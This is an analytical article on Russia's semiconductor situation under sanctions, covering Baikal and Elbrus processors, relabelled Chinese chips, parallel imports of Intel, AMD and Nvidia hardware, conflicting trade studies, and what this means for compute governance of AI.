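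Baikal has not disclosed who makes Baikal-U. www1.ru says the factory is probably in Asia. If the production figures are roughly right, a foreign foundry has been willing to make large numbers of chips for a sanctioned Russian company. The foundry is unlikely to be in Taiwan, because Baikal-U runs at eight times the 25 MHz limit in Taiwan's rules. But Baikal-U is a microcontroller and can use an older process than Baikal-S, so Baikal has many more factories to approach.

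### How far a microcontroller is from a server processor

| | Baikal-U | Baikal-S |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 3 (32-bit) | 48 (64-bit) |
| Clock speed | two cores at 200 MHz, one at 100 MHz | 2.0–2.5 GHz |
| Working memory | 192 KB, on the chip | separate modules, through six memory connections |
| Typical use | meters, sensors, motors | servers, data storage |

Baikal-U cannot replace any of the processors that Baikal lost in 2022. The combined clock speed of its cores is 0.5 GHz, while that of Baikal-S is at least 96 GHz (48 cores at 2 GHz each), nearly 200 times as much. The real performance gap is wider because a server core does more in each cycle.

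Memory is an even bigger obstacle. A server with 128 GB has about 700,000 times as much working memory as Baikal-U, which has far too little for a desktop operating system or a database. At a forum in Sochi in October 2026, exhibitors showed the chip running a clone of the NES, Nintendo's 1980s games console, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian chipmakers demo homegrown RISC-V and Arm chips with retro games*.

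The business is small too. At the Reglab contract price of about 670 roubles per chip, selling 1 million chips a year would bring in about 670 million roubles. That is a little over 3 million roubles (about $39,000) per employee, before manufacturing costs.

### An AI chip without silicon

Baikal's most ambitious current project is Baikal-AI-E1, a processor for running AI models inside drones, robots and industrial cameras. The company presents it as an equivalent of Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for the same kind of work. It does not compete with the chips used to train large AI models, although Baikal also plans processors for data centres, according to *Baikal builds Russia’s Nvidia alternative* (Peddie, 2026).

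In autumn 2026 Baikal demonstrated the chip's main computing block, which performs many similar calculations at once, as a graphics processor does. The prototype recognised people in real time. It ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure to imitate a new design, so that they can find mistakes before paying for manufacture (Dexter, 2026, *«Байкал Электроникс» готовит Baikal-AI-E1*). Baikal has also written the software needed to run programs on the chip, and claims that it can run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. If this is true, customers could move existing AI programs to the chip with little rewriting.

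The demonstration shows that the design works in principle, but Baikal will not know the chip's speed, power consumption or size until it has a silicon version. Progress has been slow. When reports of an AI project first appeared in July 2023, a Russian commentator cited by Exovera expected it to take three years and cost 2 billion roubles (about $20 million at the time). Three years later, Baikal had a prototype of one block. The estimated cost was about three times what the company could hope to earn from a million microcontrollers.

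The commentator also expected Baikal to need a foreign manufacturer, and it still does. A foundry willing to make cheap microcontrollers may be unable to make an AI processor or unwilling to take the risk. Peddie describes Baikal as moving from selling processors towards selling designs. That would let it earn money from work its engineers can finish in Moscow, but its customers would then have to find the foundry.

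## What does Russia compute with instead?

Russia still computes mainly with Intel and AMD processors. About 97 per cent of the equipment in government agencies runs on Intel chips and another 2 per cent on AMD's, according to www1.ru's *"Elbrus" is back in service*. All other processors, including every Russian design, make up the remaining 1 per cent or so, even though procurement rules favour Russian products. For AI, Russia depends on Nvidia's chips, which have become much harder to get since 2024.

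### A print server without a processor

The Katyusha Group, which makes printers, built a print server around Baikal-M. The server manages an organisation's printers and protects the documents sent to them. According to www1.ru's *100 million rubles down the drain for import substitution*, the group stopped supplying it because too few Baikal processors were available, and has frozen the project indefinitely. Its developer, Katyusha IT, ran up debts of 150 million roubles, and creditors forgave almost 100 million of that in a settlement. It is unclear how much of the debt came from the print server.

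Switching to another chip would have required a new motherboard and rebuilt software, so Katyusha turned to other products. In 2026 the group began mass production of colour printers.

### The return of Elbrus

The closest Russian substitute for a Baikal processor is an Elbrus, from Baikal's rival MCST. TSMC made these chips too, so both companies lost their manufacturer in 2022. But MCST owns the Elbrus instruction set, so it could look for a new foundry without worrying about Arm's patents. As Urusov explains, Elbrus chips can also run programs written for Intel and AMD processors by translating the instructions. This would make it easier for customers to switch.

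The shortage caused trouble for existing customers. Igor Kashpur, an IT official at the Interior Ministry, said in 2024 that Elbrus servers had proved unreliable and that the ministry could not quickly replace one that failed, according to www1.ru's *Russia Lacks Spare Servers with "Elbrus" Microprocessors* (2024). By then MCST had also failed to fulfil a state defence order, though www1.ru (2024) does not specify what it had failed to deliver. The Ministry of Industry and Trade responded by handing management of MCST to another chip designer, ELVIS, saying that it wanted to stabilise the company and preserve the Elbrus architecture. This arrangement ended by the end of 2025, ahead of a planned sale. In January an ELVIS manager, Andrei Pimenov, replaced Alexander Kim, who had run MCST since 1992, according to www1.ru.

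In June 2026 CNews reported that MCST had resumed production in an unnamed "friendly country". The report relied on four anonymous sources, two at electronics manufacturers and two in senior management at microelectronics companies. MCST has reportedly brought in thousands of 16-core Elbrus-16S server processors and dozens of two-core Elbrus-2S3 processors, which are for laptops and industrial equipment. Both are 16 nm chips. MCST has not commented.

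The report is plausible, since people at electronics manufacturers would know whether MCST was offering them chips, even if they knew less about the factory. There is also some evidence of new products. The Russian company Sitronics had prototype Elbrus-16S servers by July, according to CNews' *Sitronics Group разработала опытные образцы высокопроизводительного сервера на базе российского процессора «Эльбрус-16С»* (2026). The server passed tests with a Russian operating system two months later, according to CNews' *Разработанный Sitronics Group сервер на процессоре «Эльбрус-16С» успешно прошел тестирование* (2026). But a few prototypes could have used chips TSMC made before the halt.

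If MCST has a new 16 nm manufacturer, it is probably Chinese, since the other places with suitable factories are close US allies or partners. That would also make it more likely that a Chinese foundry made the Baikal-S processors delivered in 2024, because a foundry willing to supply one sanctioned Russian designer might well supply another.

A few thousand chips will not change what most of the Russian state uses. MCST's largest project, a network of control centres for the security agencies, needs about a million Russian chips. Stanislav Poplavsky, a director at the electronics company Fplus, said the authorities had been unable to encourage purchases of Russian electronics while volumes were so uncertain, and that they would need several years of reliable deliveries to do so.

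### Chinese processors with Russian names

Tramplin Electronics, a Siberian company registered in April 2025, announced its first processors, called Irtysh, less than a year later. Tramplin says they use the instruction set of Loongson, a Chinese chip designer, but presents the processors as its own. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, in *The Russian company, which is less than a year old*, concludes that they are almost certainly Loongson chips with Cyrillic markings.

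The 16-core and 32-core versions have exactly the same specifications as two Loongson processors, from cache size to power consumption. The 16-core chip's matching peak of 844.8 gigaflops adds little evidence, since any chip with the same cores and clock speed would have the same peak (16 cores × 2.2 GHz × 24 calculations per cycle). The timing is better evidence that the chips are relabelled. Baikal-M took three years, and Tramplin could hardly have designed, manufactured and tested a server processor in under one. Neither company has confirmed the relabelling, and Tramplin may well be selling the chips with Loongson's agreement.

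An Irtysh may be a better processor than anything Baikal has offered. Loongson and Tramplin compare its cores with AMD and Intel designs from around 2020, whereas Baikal compared Baikal-S with processors from 2017. But if the design is Loongson's, the chip does little to make Russia technologically independent. Russia would have to trust a Chinese designer not to include back doors and rely on China to keep supplying the chips.

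### Intel and AMD through third countries

Most buyers have kept using Intel and AMD processors, with the help of parallel imports. The Russian government allows these imports, which come through third countries without the trademark owner's permission. In 2023 Urusov found that processors for personal computers were still largely available but that server equipment was much harder to find. He predicted that the computing power available to Russian companies and state agencies would keep falling.

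Official figures appear to support him, but they probably greatly overstate the fall in imports. Russian customs recorded imports of 37,000 Intel and AMD processors in 2024, down from 537,000 in 2023, according to TechSpot. But a single Russian computer maker, Rikor, says it bought more than 120,000 processors in 2024, about 30 per cent more than the year before and over three times the official total for the whole country. Industry executives told reporters that importers often declare processors as part of a broader category of goods, or send them through hubs where the final description never reaches Russian customs, according to Notebookcheck.

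The server market does not fit Urusov's forecast well either. CNews reported in July 2026 that spending on servers had risen by 30 per cent to 180 billion roubles, while the number delivered was unchanged from a year earlier. The extra money went on memory and storage, which had become much more expensive. Steady deliveries suggest that total computing power has not been shrinking, although the new servers may be less powerful than those Russian buyers would choose with access to the whole market.

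### What the trade studies found

The most detailed studies track 50 types of "common high priority" goods that Russia needs for its weapons, with integrated circuits in the top tier. The KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, publishes a quarterly update. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, add up the exports that Russia's trading partners report, because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, a study for the French research centre CEPII, compare each product's import volumes in 2021 and 2023. They count a product as fully replaced if imports from countries outside the sanctions made up for the whole loss. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* compares trading partners' reports with Russia's customs records.

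| | Goods and period | Change in Russia's imports | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | all priority goods, up to late 2025 | value down by more than half | about four times what China's other customers pay, for goods from China in 2025 |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | all priority goods, 2021 and 2023 | 73 per cent of products fully replaced | up 122 per cent |
| *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* | integrated circuits, 2020 to 2023, from Russian records | up from $50–150 million a month to $200–300 million | not given |

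The choice of records seems to be the main reason these results conflict. Russia's trading partners reported sharply lower exports of top-tier chips after the invasion, while Russian records showed higher imports of the same chips. Sellers have good reason to hide this trade, since the United States may punish them for it. In the first edition of the KSE tracker, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) acknowledge that their method systematically undercounts evasion. The United Arab Emirates, for example, reports no detailed figures, though it supplied about 5 per cent of Russia's priority imports in 2023.

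Early in the war, the US Commerce Department estimated that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70 per cent, but Reuters bought customs records and found that the declared value of chip imports had "risen sharply", according to The Moscow Times (2024).

The Russian records are probably the better guide to chip imports up to 2023, but a higher value does not necessarily mean more chips. If chip prices rose by 122 per cent, like those of priority goods in general, $200 million bought as many chips as $90 million had before, which is within the pre-war range. On this rough calculation, Russia was getting about as many chips as before the war and paying more than twice as much for each.

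Even figures from Russian records vary a lot. The news site Vyorstka, using classified customs data, counted $502 million in foreign microchip imports in the first half of 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Imports $500M in Foreign-Made Microchips So Far in 2023* (2023). That is about $84 million a month, less than half the roughly $200 million a month that the comparison of customs records gives for that period. The two may have counted different sets of chips. The leaked Russian records have been incomplete since 2023, so there is no good way to check the more recent KSE figures.

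China already charged Russia more than its other customers in 2021, before the sanctions, perhaps because Russian buyers wanted better products or bought in smaller quantities. Across all suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 per cent above the world price for most of the war. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the general rise in Russia's import prices to sellers taking larger profits. Transport and insurance added only about 3 per cent.

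China's share of the priority goods rose from between 25 and 30 per cent before the war to between 75 and 85 per cent. For processors, however, Hong Kong replaced most of the lost Western supply. Risinger and Hilgenstock think many of these chips may still be Western products, resold through Hong Kong. A Nikkei Asia investigation supports this for 2022. It found 3,292 chip shipments to Russia worth at least $100,000 each, and about 70 per cent of them contained products from leading US makers, according to Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2023).

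Routes can also close quickly. Russia's monthly imports of one group of electronics from India reached $137 million in August 2024, compared with about $10 million or less in a typical month of 2023. In September they fell to $7 million. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they risked sanctions for handling such trade.

Customs data cannot show Russia's computing capacity. A single customs code covers both processors and controllers, so a cheap washing machine part and a server chip can be counted in the same total. The data also rarely identify the final user. Vyorstka found that 11 of the 25 largest importers of chips with both civilian and military uses directly supplied the defence industry, but this does not show which chips went into weapons and which into office computers.

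### AI chips

Companies train large AI models on chips called accelerators, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). The supercomputers that Russia uses for training date from before the war and contain older Nvidia chips, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Russian companies keep data centre details confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many accelerators the two main AI developers, Sberbank and Yandex, now have.

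Some newer hardware has arrived through parallel imports, but deliveries seem to have fallen. Kodik, a Russian vendor, estimates that deliveries of GPU servers by this route fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, while the wait grew from two months to six, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). Others in the industry describe the same trend. Artem Karanovich, head of AI at the Russian software firm Reksoft, said in a sponsored interview in Vedomosti that Nvidia was steadily tightening its control over parallel imports.

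Training servers usually hold eight accelerators, so 50 of them would contain about 400. By comparison, the Kazakh company Freedom Holding plans to order up to 300 servers with Nvidia's recent B300 chips for a single cluster, or up to about 2,400 accelerators at eight per server.

Russian firms still advertise powerful machines. In December 2025, Delta Computers launched a server that can hold up to 20 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators, which the US bans from export to Russia, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Delta presumably expects its customers to find some H200s, but we can't tell from a product launch how many servers it has sold.

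Russian companies' use of cloud GPUs grew sixfold in the year to the first half of 2026, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. The most widely used card among the companies surveyed was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card from 2021. Its 16 GB of memory, compared with 141 GB on an H200, is enough to run a small model but makes it a poor choice for training a large one. In a 2026 digest, Sber (Sberbank) listed the shortage of computing power as a major constraint on the Russian AI market.

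The government may have to relax import substitution to meet this demand. In October 2026, according to CNews, an official working group proposed allowing foreign GPUs in state information systems and critical infrastructure because there were no Russian ones. The digital development ministry replied that other government bodies would need to agree and that the systems would have to remain secure.

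Russian AI has fallen behind partly because of chip shortages, but the Carnegie Endowment also blames the war itself and the emigration of large numbers of specialists. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius from the Netherlands. In 2025, Nebius signed a contract worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI.

### From chips to control of AI

Supporters of compute governance want to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring access to chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators, which are physical objects that governments can count and track. A handful of companies design them, TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and the most advanced factories depend on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Because of this concentration, they argue, a few governments acting together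 could decide who gets enough chips to train such a model, or require the buyers to follow safety rules. The same concentration is why Baikal lost its manufacturer.

Critics reply that smugglers will get around the controls. Russia's experience with ordinary processors gives this view considerable support, since Rikor says it alone bought more than 100,000 in a year. These chips are small, and distributors worldwide sell them in huge numbers. But AI servers are expensive and come from far fewer suppliers, so a large order is harder to hide.

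Risinger and colleagues report that smugglers have used dummy servers to disguise American GPUs on their way to China. But they argue that large-scale evasion usually depends on a network of willing distributors in countries that do not enforce the controls. Kodik's estimate suggests that Russia's network can no longer supply AI servers in large numbers. Smuggling is therefore a weaker objection to controls on training large models than to controls on weapons or small AI systems, which may need only a few hundred chips.

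Chinese substitutes are a more serious long-term problem for compute governance, because a country that can buy good accelerators from China does not need Nvidia or TSMC. According to Karanovich, Chinese chips already meet up to half of China's GPU demand. Russian buyers are interested, and CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* compares the available Chinese replacements.

The substitutes have not yet solved Russia's problem. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to its most advanced chips, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Karanovich says that Chinese GPUs do not work properly with Russian operating systems, lack English documentation and only partly support programs written for Nvidia's software. Reksoft is setting up a laboratory to help customers with such problems, so he has an interest in stressing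 them. Still, engineers can fix software, and these problems should shrink if enough Russian companies buy the chips. Getting enough of the best chips may be harder, since Chinese AI companies want them too.

Russian companies could also use chips that never enter Russia. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian data centres in 2026, Putin signed a decree allowing companies to use data centres abroad with the security services' permission. Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate, because Nvidia sells to companies there and its president has publicly welcomed Sberbank and Yandex. Freedom Holding plans to build a cluster there, but there is no evidence that it will serve Russian customers, and the company's founder, Timur Turlov, cut his business ties with Russia in 2022. Sberbank and Yandex have not said whether they will move any work abroad. If they did, the chips they used would not appear in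 Russian customs records, and controls on shipping chips to Russia would not be enough to stop them.
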